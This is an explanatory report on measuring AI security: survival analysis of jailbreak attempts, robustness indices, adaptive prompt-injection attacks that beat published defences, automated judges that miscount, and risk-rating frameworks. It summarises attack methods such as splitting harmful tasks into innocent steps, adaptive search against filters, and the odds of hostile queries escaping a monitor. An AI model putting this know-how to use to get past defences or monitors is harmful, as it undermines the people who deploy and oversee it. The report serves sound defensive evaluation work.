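The average effort a successful attack takes doesn't show whether most successes come early or late. Medical researchers use survival analysis to deal with a similar problem when they study how long patients live after treatment. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply it to attacks on AI agents in *Helpful to a Fault*.

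In their test, one language model breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and another tries to talk the target agent through them. Each such plan is a strategy. The attacker may try up to ten strategies, with up to ten turns of conversation for each. Talokar and colleagues record T, the number of the first strategy that succeeds, and define

survival(s) = P(T > s)

discovery(s) = P(T ≤ s) = 1 − survival(s)

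Survival is the probability that the agent is still unbroken after s strategies, and discovery is the probability that it has been broken by then. Adding up the discovery values for s from 1 to 10 gives a single score. Suppose two agents both fail on 60% of tasks within ten strategies. If all of the first agent's failures come at the first strategy, it scores 10 × 0.6 = 6. If the second agent's failures are spread evenly over the ten strategies, it scores 0.06 + 0.12 + … + 0.60 = 3.3. An attacker who stops after ten strategies would use an average of 4.6 per task on the first agent and 7.3 on the second.

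Some tests end before any attack succeeds, so the tester knows only that T is larger than the number of strategies tried. Statisticians call these cases censored. Suppose a first strategy breaks 20 of 100 cases, and the provider then blocks the tester's accounts in 30 of the remaining 80. A second strategy breaks 10 of the 50 cases left. Counting the blocked cases as failed attacks would give a success rate of 30%. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the shares of tested cases that each strategy fails to break, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives a success rate of 36%. This estimate is reliable only if the blocked cases were no easier or harder to break than the others. Talokar and colleagues tried all ten strategies on every case that stayed unbroken, so for their data the estimator gives the same answer as simple counting.

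Of five agents, the one built on Qwen3-Next broke soonest and most often, and the one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 held out best. The agents ranked in the same order however many strategies the attacker had, so the attacker's final success rates would have given the same ranking. The survival score adds most when two agents' curves cross or end at the same success rate.

The hazard is a more widely useful quantity. It is the chance that the next attempt succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. If attempts are independent and all cases are equally hard, the hazard stays constant. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection test of Claude Opus 4.5, it was 4.7% at the first attempt, averaged about 3.9% from the second to the tenth, and averaged about 0.65% after that. An attacker who has failed ten times therefore has good reason to move to an easier case.

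The ratio of two hazards shows how much a single factor matters. When Talokar and colleagues attacked Qwen3-Next in Telugu, the hazard was between 0.44 and 0.74 times as high as in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times as high as in English. An owner could compare an agent with and without a defence in the same way. The method assumes that the ratio is the same for every strategy, so it would give misleading results for a defence that stops only the obvious attempts.

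### Comparing costs with and without a defence

An owner who already has a model may only want to know how much harder a defence makes it to break. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a Defense Robustness Index for this purpose:

cost per success = average effort per request / attack success rate

index = cost per success with the defence / cost per success without it

An index of 5 means the attacker needs five times as much effort for each success. Because the index is a ratio, the unit of effort cancels out. Miah and colleagues count conversation turns for some attacks, and separate attempts or rounds of rewriting for others.

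They used it to test their own defence, which trains a model to look for signs of manipulation across the whole conversation before it answers. The index ranged from 3.1 to 122 for seven attacks, with a median of 6.5. The 122 is very uncertain because it comes from an attack that succeeded on only two of 120 requests (1.7%), compared with 86.7% without the defence. A third success would have reduced the index to about 81. Allowing only for chance in those two successes gives a range of roughly 35 to 1,000. The 122 is also the least relevant of the seven results, since an attacker who can choose would use a different attack.

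The index also depends on when the tester gives up. Suppose that attacks on a defended model succeed at the first attempt for 10% of requests and never succeed for the rest. If the tester stops after ten attempts per request, the average is 9.1 attempts per request, or 91 per success. If the tester stops after 100, the average is 901 attempts per success, although the defence is the same. Two suppliers' indices are therefore comparable only if both suppliers used the same attacks and the same limit on attempts.

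### Hours of expert work

The most difficult jailbreaks usually take human skill, which neither FLOPs nor the price of calls includes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures how long its experts needed. For certain kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

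The institute's experts nevertheless found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. This is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break two models, because the institute tested earlier models and its experts could change their approach as they went, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance.

Protection was also very uneven within the same systems. Davies reports it took five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. He also found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. General ability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a buyer can't assume a more capable model is harder to break. The institute, quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, says robustness usually depends on how much effort and money a company has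 put into its defences.

A few very skilled people needed seven hours, and they may have learned from every model they had broken before. A novice might need weeks or never succeed. The time needed can also fall suddenly when somebody automates the work, as the institute did with its method from February 2026. A developer who relied on the seven-hour figure would then have to find out how much computation replaces those hours.

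### What each unit leaves out

The four units can rank the same defences differently because each one leaves out some of the attacker's costs.

| Unit | What it measures well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on calls | The attacker's bill at current prices | Building the tools, skilled labour, the risk of being caught |
| FLOPs | Computation, whatever the hardware | Human skill, who pays for the computation, the risk of being caught |
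| Queries | How often the defender has a chance to notice | Work done on other models, the cost of each query |
| Expert hours | The skill and patience required | Computation, differences between people, later automation |

Queries matter even when they are cheap, because each one risks detection. If a monitor has a 1% chance of noticing each hostile query, an attacker has an 82% chance of sending 20 unnoticed but only an 8% chance of sending 250. FAR.AI's hypothetical attacker needs to try about 16 combinations to break Grok. Even if the first 15 all fail the cheap trial, the attacker must send more than 220 plainly harmful requests and would have only an 11% chance of escaping notice. The $58 estimate does not account for this risk.

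Menon and Cheng try to take the number of queries into account by giving less credit to slow successes:

credit for a success = 1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

K is the number of queries after the first, and N is the most that the tester allows. The idea is sensible, but the formula doesn't carry it out well. A success that uses every permitted query still scores 0.8, whether the limit is 20 or 250. In the experiments, the iterative attack always received the full deduction, so its adjusted score was exactly 80% of its ordinary success rate for all three models. The adjustment therefore didn't show which model took longer to break. Reporting the number of queries would be more useful.

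Some systems are also harder to query than others. An attacker can send 200 messages to the insurer's chatbot with almost no effort or expense, but sending 200 queries to its claims model means filing 200 claims. Each claim needs a policy and a plausible story, and somebody would probably notice long before the last one. If fooling a model takes 200 queries, that may therefore be enough to protect a claims model but not a chatbot.

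An owner can bring most of these costs together in a rough bill:

attacker's cost = tools + hours × hourly wage + queries × price per query + accounts lost × cost of replacing each

Suppose an attacker already has the tools and needs one hour of work at $50 and 220 queries costing $58 in total, for a bill of $108. If the insurer's log team suspends an account after every 20 hostile queries, the attacker loses 11 accounts. At $5 each, they add $55, which raises the bill by about half. If opening an account requires a real insurance policy that costs $300, they add $3,300. In that case, checking who opens accounts raises the cost of an attack far more than a moderate improvement in the model would.

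Whether a higher cost deters an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, since perfect robustness is out of reach. If stolen customer files are worth $2,000, raising the cost of an attack from $58 to $278 will not stop a thief who cares only about profit, but raising it to $3,400 might. Reuse makes attackers harder to deter, because a universal jailbreak that costs $3,400 to find costs only $3.40 per user if the finder shares it with 1,000 people. An attacker who can't afford to break one model may also turn to another. The insurer should therefore estimate the cost of each successful use as well as the cost of the first success, and how quickly it could block a jailbreak once people start to share it.

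## Testing whether a score can be trusted

Suppose a supplier offers the insurer a mail filter and says that only 1% of prompt injections get through. That figure could mislead in four ways. The testers may have used attacks that weren't tailored to this filter. The program that counted the successes may have miscounted. The figure may not measure the same thing as a rival's. And the supplier may have trained the filter on the test.

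### Attacks that ignore the defence

Developers mostly test defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general search method not adjusted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

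The adaptive attacks all worked by trying a prompt, scoring the result and using the score to improve the next prompt. For each defence, the team chose the search method that looked most promising. It also ran an online contest with over 500 human attackers. Two of the defences add wording to keep the model on the user's task. Fixed attacks had beaten them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks beat both over 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, was beaten 2% of the time by fixed attacks and 96% of the time by adaptive ones.

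The defence MELON runs a model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action again. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time when it knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when it knew exactly how MELON worked, a smaller difference than one might expect.

These are worst-case figures. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computation. When they attacked filters, their search could also see each filter's confidence score, which a stranger who emails the insurer could not. They accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. The filter PIGuard let through only 71%, but this doesn't show that it is the best of the 12 defences, because the team tested different defences on different tasks.

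Tests of image classifiers had already overstated how well defences worked. Talluri reports that Anish Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. These defences suffered from gradient masking, which means that damaging changes still exist but the calculations an attacker uses to find them point in the wrong direction. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences. That same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 defended models. Accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. A later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, so a standard test also goes out of date.

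The results often show when an attack is weak. An attacker who can read a model's parameters should do at least as well as one who can only send queries, because they can ignore the extra information. If they do worse, their search for an attack has probably failed. Likewise, an adaptive attacker should do at least as well as a fixed one, because they can reuse the fixed attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, which restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%, so either the difference was due to chance or the adaptive attack was weak. The sample size is only three, presumably three runs, so this is encouraging but thin evidence that the defence holds.

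*RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence, handles a similar result well. The adaptive attack works by building on partial successes, and it had none against most of the defended models. The paper treats this as a failed test, not as a success rate of zero that a supplier could advertise, and leaves open whether the defended models are robust to adaptive attacks.

Other tests from 2026 mostly confirm that fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, though by varying amounts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on Llama-3.1-8B it rose by 11.5 points. The defences tested included PIGuard, MELON and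 MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks on the strongest of the defences succeeded up to 50% of the time, compared with 71% to 96% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The models and tasks differed, but attacks labelled "adaptive" clearly vary widely in strength.

One kind of defence did hold in a larger test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the test involved a few embedded secrets, and a program can search for a known secret fairly easily. The insurer's task is harder because it has no list of every sentence that might reveal a customer's illness.

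Automated attackers may also miss weaknesses that people find. On a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers succeeded 100% of the time. A scenario counted as broken by humans if any participant broke it, so the number of participants probably explains part of the difference. Even so, the insurer could learn a good deal by giving a skilled tester a full description of the filter and a week to get past it.

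### Judges that miscount

Reading thousands of responses takes too long, so testers usually leave the counting to a program. The program can wrongly flag a harmless response as a success (a false positive) or overlook a real success (a miss). Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels for 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless responses, or 2.3%, and missed 58 of 246 real jailbreaks, or 23.6%. With these errors, the rate a tester should expect to measure is

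measured rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If the true success rate is 1%, the measured rate is 0.764 × 1% + 2.3% × 99%, or 3.0%. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate is 39.4%. The judge therefore makes a strong defence look worse than it is and a weak one look better. Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)

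The two error rates are estimates, with 95% intervals of 1.1% to 4.4% for false positives and 18.7% to 29.3% for misses. The last column below shows how much the answer changes when both rates are at the ends of their intervals.

| Measured success rate | Corrected rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 1.0% | 0% to 2.7% |
| 10.0% | 10.4% | 7% to 13% |
| 39.4% | 50% | 45% to 55% |

The correction is useful for weak defences but is of little use for strong ones. A defence that never failed would still have a measured rate of about 2.3%, so a buyer can't tell whether a defence measured at 3% is worse than one measured at 2%.

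The way Timm and colleagues chose their sample adds to the uncertainty. For the two models that were jailbroken most often, they picked roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had flagged and had not flagged. Of the 206 unflagged responses, 58 (28%) were real jailbreaks. In a test where the judge flags only a quarter of responses, the larger unflagged share would contain many more missed jailbreaks, and the same 28% would imply that the judge misses about 47% of all jailbreaks. Reviewers also rechecked only the 84 responses where the judge and the first human label disagreed, which could only raise the judge's measured accuracy. Before this recheck, the error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

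The reviewers confirmed no jailbreaks for the two well-defended models in the sample, so the judge's miss rate on such models is unknown. Timm and colleagues argue that judging errors do not affect their comparison between models, but the nearly equal miss rates behind that argument (23.0% and 24.7%) come only from the two weak models.

A judge's misses matter more when a test has a pass mark. In the FAR.AI study, a jailbreak needed a measured success rate of 75% to count as universal. Given the judge's overall error rates, it would have to work on about 98% of requests to average 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks and had no false positives, so even a jailbreak that always worked would average only 67%. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four main models. It can't be the full explanation, because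 ten of the expert's combinations did pass in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. The judge may miss fewer of the most blatant answers.

Other judges can be much worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several on 596 responses that people had labelled. A classifier built for the purpose found 97.4% of the real successes, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless, so it would overstate the number of successes by about 17%. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the real successes. The worst would report about one success for every 15 that occurred. The paper recommends correcting success rates for wrongly flagged responses, but that correction alone would not account for the 94% of successes that the worst judge missed.

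Attackers can also exploit a judge's errors by accident. If an automated search tries 100 prompts for one request, and each harmless response has an independent 2.3% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 90%. The search then stops and counts that false positive as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that it is often unclear whether a new attack succeeds more often or just triggers more of the judge's errors. Nasr and colleagues addressed this problem by checking their attacks by hand.

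The insurer can do much the same with little effort. If a test of 1,000 attacks on the mail filter produces 30 apparent successes, somebody can read all 30 in an afternoon and remove the false positives. To estimate how many successful attacks the scoring missed, they would also need to read a random sample of the other 970.

### Scores that measure different things

Two accurate scores may still not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its probability well. For example, comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate is a poor way to judge the drugs, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues find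 that this kind of mistake is common in tests of AI systems.

One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a well-known gradient attack on the same model. The first figure came from generating 392 responses to each request and taking the best one, and the second came from generating a single response. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the two figures cannot show which method is better.

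Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition achieves by itself. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes responses highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition may account for most of that method's apparent effectiveness.

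A defence's score likewise depends on the number of attempts. Gray Swan's failure rate of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon is for an attacker with 15 attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that 13% of attacks on the same model succeeded when the attacker had 150 queries, and 34% at the largest budget. A supplier that builds on this model could therefore quote any of these three rates. The tests also used different attacks and scenarios, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference.

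The choice of requests can distort a score too. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A filter that blocked all ten would look very safe in this test, even though some of those requests were harmless.

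Using the same judge for two systems does not guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose 50% of attacks succeed against each system, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, the judge finds 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, for a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it finds 90% and wrongly flags 30%, for a measured rate of 60%. The systems are equally safe, but their scores differ by 14 points. This can happen in practice if one model refuses in an unusual way that the judge mistakes for compliance, as researchers found with Claude 2.1.

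A buyer can rarely fix a bad comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues often found published definitions of success ambiguous, and they had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough. The insurer should therefore ask each supplier for the full log of attempts and responses, as well as the final percentage. It can then count successes per attempt or per task for both products, and check the judge on each product separately.

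### Tests that leak

Once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or not. The score then improves on the attacks in the test but may be a poor guide to how the system handles new ones. MetaSecAlign's jump from 2% to 96% shows how wide the gap between known and new attacks can be, although the attacker in that comparison was also stronger. Developers also block well-known prompts one by one. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the exact versions.

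The usual remedy is to keep test material secret. Maple and colleagues withhold the attacks in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, and the consortium's related safety benchmark divides more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private test set. Secrecy does not stop a developer from training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, so Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of what the system can do.

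Responsible disclosure can also make a test less informative when it is reused. Timm and colleagues gave the companies full details of the successful jailbreaks before publication so that they could improve their safeguards. If a later model resists the same 1,500 combinations, its developer may have made it more robust in general or may have blocked only the disclosed jailbreaks. Evaluators would need to test new combinations to find out which.

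If there is leakage, the filter will stop more old attacks than new ones of equal difficulty. Suppose it stops 98 of 100 published injections but only 80 of 100 that the insurer's staff write in the same styles. The new injections may be better attacks, so the staff should also try both sets on an assistant with no filter. If both sets succeed equally often there, the filter has probably learned the published list.

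### The case against security scores

Some critics think these problems cannot be fixed one at a time. In *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed attempts between 1981 and 2008 to measure the security of computer systems. He found that researchers had rarely checked their methods against data from systems in use, and that many of their assumptions came from other fields, with little evidence that they held in security. His objection applies even to a score that passes all four checks, because a measurement that is sound in a test may not predict losses in use.

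*No Security Meter for AI*, by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML, 2026), makes a similar case about AI. It compares the field with software security in the late 1990s, when companies hired experts to try to break into their systems and treated these penetration tests as a measure of security. Gary McGraw, one of the paper's authors, calls such a test a "badness-ometer" because it can show that a system is bad but not that it is secure.

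BIML considers AI benchmarks worse still, because they measure narrow skills and publishing them contaminates them. It cites researchers at UC Berkeley who found ways to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing any task. It also points out that a model can be good at security work without being secure itself.

BIML would rather judge how an organisation builds its systems. It recommends controlling where training data come from, looking inside models, and finding out which checks during development reliably reduce risk. The software industry made a similar move, from penetration tests to standards for the development process. The advice is sensible, but finding out which checks reliably reduce risk still requires some way to measure risk.

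### Whether rankings are enough

As a buyer, the insurer only has to choose between proposals, so a score that ranks them correctly would be enough, even if its absolute value were wrong. BIML partly concedes this by accepting benchmarks as a way to compare models on specific tasks. Buying nothing is also a decision, so the insurer cannot wait for scientific proof.

Some rankings are stable. The order of the models in the FAR.AI study stayed the same under every change to the cost assumptions. The random and expert searches also gave similar rankings of the weakest domains on the two models they could break, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). But both searches used the same collection of techniques and the same judge, and neither result shows that the rankings would hold under a new kind of attack.

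Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three very different attacks on several families of related models, which allows a harder test. Three of these families provide ten pairs of models to compare. For nine pairs, no two attacks disagreed about which model was more robust, judging by success within ten queries. The exception was Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version, where the safety training helped against two attacks and hurt against the third. This was also the only pair that differed by training dedicated to safety, which is the comparison closest to what someone buying a defence wants to know about. One pair is weak evidence, but Talluri notes that new attacks have also reversed the order of image classifiers on leaderboards.

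Fixed attacks are particularly unreliable for ranking strong defences. When every product lets through 1% or 2% of attacks, the ranking depends on chance and on errors in judging which attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Accepting a lower standard of proof also helps only if the insurer would choose less well without the ranking. Suppose a ranking of two filters has a 70% chance of being right, and the insurer's security staff would pick the better one 80% of the time without it. If their errors are independent, the staff are right 90% of the time when they agree with the ranking and 63% of the time when they disagree with it. The insurer should therefore follow its staff in both cases, so the ranking never changes the choice. The ranking would be worth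 following if the staff were only guessing. None of the studies above measures how often either is right, so Verendel's objection still stands.

In the meantime, the insurer can put more trust in a large gap between scores than in a small one. The FAR.AI random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on one model and none on another. Judging errors of the size measured so far are very unlikely to explain that difference, so the insurer can reasonably use it to choose between those models for its chatbot, at least against known techniques. If two mail filters let through 1% and 3% of a fixed list of attacks, the insurer should treat them as tied and choose by price and how many genuine messages each blocks.

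## Estimating how likely and how harmful each attack is

To choose between defending its mail and defending its claims model, the insurer needs to know what each attack class costs it, and the success rate is only part of that:

expected loss = attempts in a period × chance that each succeeds × harm of a success

With invented figures, a year at the insurer might look like this:

| Attack class | Attempts | Chance each succeeds | Harm of a success | Expected loss |
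|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2,000 | 1% | £1,000 | £20,000 |
| Evasion of the claims model | 40 | 25% | £4,000 | £40,000 |
| Membership inference | 0.1 | 60% | £100,000 | £6,000 |

Membership inference has the highest success rate but costs the least because hardly anybody tries it. If 20,000 hostile emails arrived instead of 2,000, prompt injection would cost £200,000 and become the most expensive attack, even though the assistant would be just as robust.

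The number of attempts has to be counted in the same unit as the success rate, such as participants or messages. Multiplying the share of participants who broke a model in Gray Swan's November contest by the number of messages they sent would overstate the successes about ninefold. The formula also treats each success as a separate loss, although stealing the same customer file twice does little extra harm.

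Testing supplies the success rate. The number of attempts and the harm have to come from somewhere else.

### Ratings in place of measurements

Many organisations rate likelihood and harm on a scale instead of estimating them. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains, an assessor gives each jailbreak four ratings from 0 to 3:

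- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- capability scope, or how many unrelated kinds of attack it works for
- ease of deployment, or how little skill and supervision it needs
- ease of discovery, or how easily somebody could find it

The first two ratings make up severity and the other two make up likelihood. The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a grade from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how far the other ratings can move the grade, because a jailbreak matters little if it only gives attackers what they can already get elsewhere.

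"Likelihood" here means how easy an attack is. A jailbreak that anyone can look up gets a 3 for discovery whether ten people use it or ten thousand. The harm also falls on people other than the insurer. If somebody uses its chatbot to write malware, the victims are strangers, and the insurer's own loss depends on its reputation and legal liability. Nobody has validated the framework yet. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. Business Standard reports that the Forum still plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

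Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July 2026. In both schemes, a jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today gets a zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it makes ratings from different years hard to compare, since a falling average could mean better safeguards or better hacking tools outside the model.

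The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, has a scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents. Version 0.8 starts from the base score that a weakness gets under CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. OWASP then adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

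To get the factor total, the assessor scores ten characteristics, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the scores. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if somebody has only demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the weakness is theoretical.

Suppose the insurer's email assistant has a weakness with a base score of 5 and a factor total of 6, and somebody has demonstrated an exploit. The uplift is 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.9, so the score without defences is 7.9, which is "high". If criminals were using the exploit against the insurer every day, the score would be 8.0. OWASP justifies the small difference by pointing out that many exploits against agents are plain text, which anyone can reuse. Easy reuse is a reason to expect attacks soon, but it doesn't show how many there will be.

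The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A filter that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% could therefore both reduce the score by a third, although the second lets through only a hundredth as many attacks. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments.

The assessor also has some choice about where to record a defence. If a person must now approve everything the assistant sends, the assessor could lower the autonomy factor from 1 to 0, which gives a score of 7.4, still "high". Recording the same approval as a strong mitigation instead gives 5.3, or "medium".

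### Adding and multiplying ranks

Ratings like these are ordinal, which means that a 3 is worse than a 2 but not by any stated amount. Arithmetic on them can put attacks in the wrong order. Suppose an assessor rates frequency and harm from 1 to 3, with these meanings:

| Rating | Successes a year | Harm of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | £100 |
| 2 | 3 | £1,000 |
| 3 | 10 | £100,000 |

A nuisance attack with a frequency of 3 and a harm of 1 costs £1,000 a year. A moderate attack with a 2 for both costs £3,000. A rare disaster with a frequency of 1 and a harm of 3 costs £100,000. Adding the ratings gives 4 for all three attacks. Multiplying them gives 3, 4 and 3, which puts the moderate attack first, although the disaster costs 33 times as much.

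Adding the scores would rank attacks correctly if each extra point stood for the same multiple on every scale, such as ten times as much, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers they represent. Anthropic comes close to this, since it intends each severity level to be several times as serious as the one below. But a point for discoverability would also have to be worth as much as a point for capability gain, and neither Anthropic nor the Forum has published evidence that it is.

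A weighted sum also allows high scores on some parts to offset a zero on an essential one. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak out of 10, with 25% of the weight on the share of vendors affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on how well the technique transfers between subjects and 30% on the fidelity of the output. Taken literally, the formula would give 7 out of 10 to a jailbreak that got full marks on the first three parts but produced nothing useful.

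OWASP warns users not to average scores, and tells them to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equal because both are "critical". Yet it considers the gap between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because the boundary between "medium" and "high" lies between them. That boundary comes from CVSS, not from data on losses. The bands may be good enough for deciding which weakness to look at first, but the insurer cannot use any of these scores in the formula for expected loss.

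### FRAME

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, come closer to what the insurer needs, because they rank different classes of attack on one system. The owner answers a questionnaire about the system and about one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Software then calculates a risk score for each attack:

likelihood = feasibility × success rate

risk = likelihood × impact × 10

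The software calculates feasibility by multiplying the answers relevant to the attack, such as how easily this attacker could alter the training data. It puts the result on a logarithmic scale, adjusted so that the least feasible attack scores 0 and the most feasible scores 1. The success rate comes from published papers on similar attacks and systems. If no paper matches exactly, the software uses a weighted average of the rates from looser matches. Impact comes from the owner's answers about how much each kind of failure would matter.

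Stretching the scale makes it hard to compare systems. Suppose the easiest attack on the claims model has a raw feasibility of 0.5, and the easiest attack on a well-guarded system has 0.001. After stretching, both have a feasibility of 1. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless suggest merging the lists for several models into one, ordered by severity. In that list, the well-guarded system would look far more exposed than it is.

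The success rates also have weaknesses. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, and researchers tend to publish attacks that work. A language model extracted the figures, with an average accuracy of 0.8 across the 50 records that Shapira and colleagues checked by hand. The calculation also omits how often anyone attempts the attack, so even with perfect inputs the result would describe a single determined attacker rather than a year's losses.

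The impact formula also appears to contain a misprint. It multiplies (1 − severity) for each kind of harm, so a severity of 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1, although according to the text impact rises with severity. Subtracting the product from 1 would fix this.

A larger mistake affects anyone who uses the scores to choose defences. Shapira and colleagues show the benefit of adversarial training by multiplying the old risk score by the attack's success rate after training, but the old score already includes the success rate before training. If training cuts the rate from 60% to 30%, the risk score should halve, but this method lowers it by 70%. A defence that left the rate at 60% would still appear to remove 40% of the risk.

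Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems in use, including an email security product and a model that scores customer reviews. The people who worked on the systems agreed with its rankings, and a panel of three experts gave it an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. However, the experts saw the rankings first and then discussed them as a group, and people often find a plausible list convincing once they have seen it. A stronger test would have had each expert rank the attacks alone before seeing FRAME's rankings, or compared FRAME's rankings with later incidents.

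### Counting incidents

Records of real attacks don't depend on persuading experts, but they cover only the attacks that someone recorded. OWASP also publishes a list of the ten greatest risks to applications built on language models. The August 2026 edition was the first to combine a practitioner vote with a large set of incidents. Cyber Security News reports that the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and repositories of harm caused by AI, and could classify 6,639 of them. The vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%.

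Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's top ten LLM risks, as it had in the previous editions. It would not have made the list by number of incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting prompt injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database.

That may be true, but other explanations fit the same count. Attackers may seldom try, or victims may not notice, as in the contest where participants hijacked all 13 models without alerting the user. A data leak that began with an injected instruction may also be recorded only as a leak. If OWASP is right, the count is still useful for estimating losses at companies that already have good defences, where more spending might achieve little, but it is almost no help in predicting what would happen to a company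 without such defences.

The total of 7,714 is also not a count of attacks. An entry in a vulnerability database describes a flaw, which attackers may have used thousands of times or never. Many of the recorded harms involve no attacker. Misinformation, for example, is among the most common risks by incident count, and a model can produce it without being attacked.

Sources differ on where votes and records agree. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, as saying that votes and records agree most clearly on excessive agency, which ranks third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Infosecurity Magazine reports close agreement on the disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks second. Neither is an attack class in the sense used here. Excessive agency mainly determines how much harm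 a successful prompt injection can do, so evidence about it helps estimate the last term of the expected loss more than the number of attempts.

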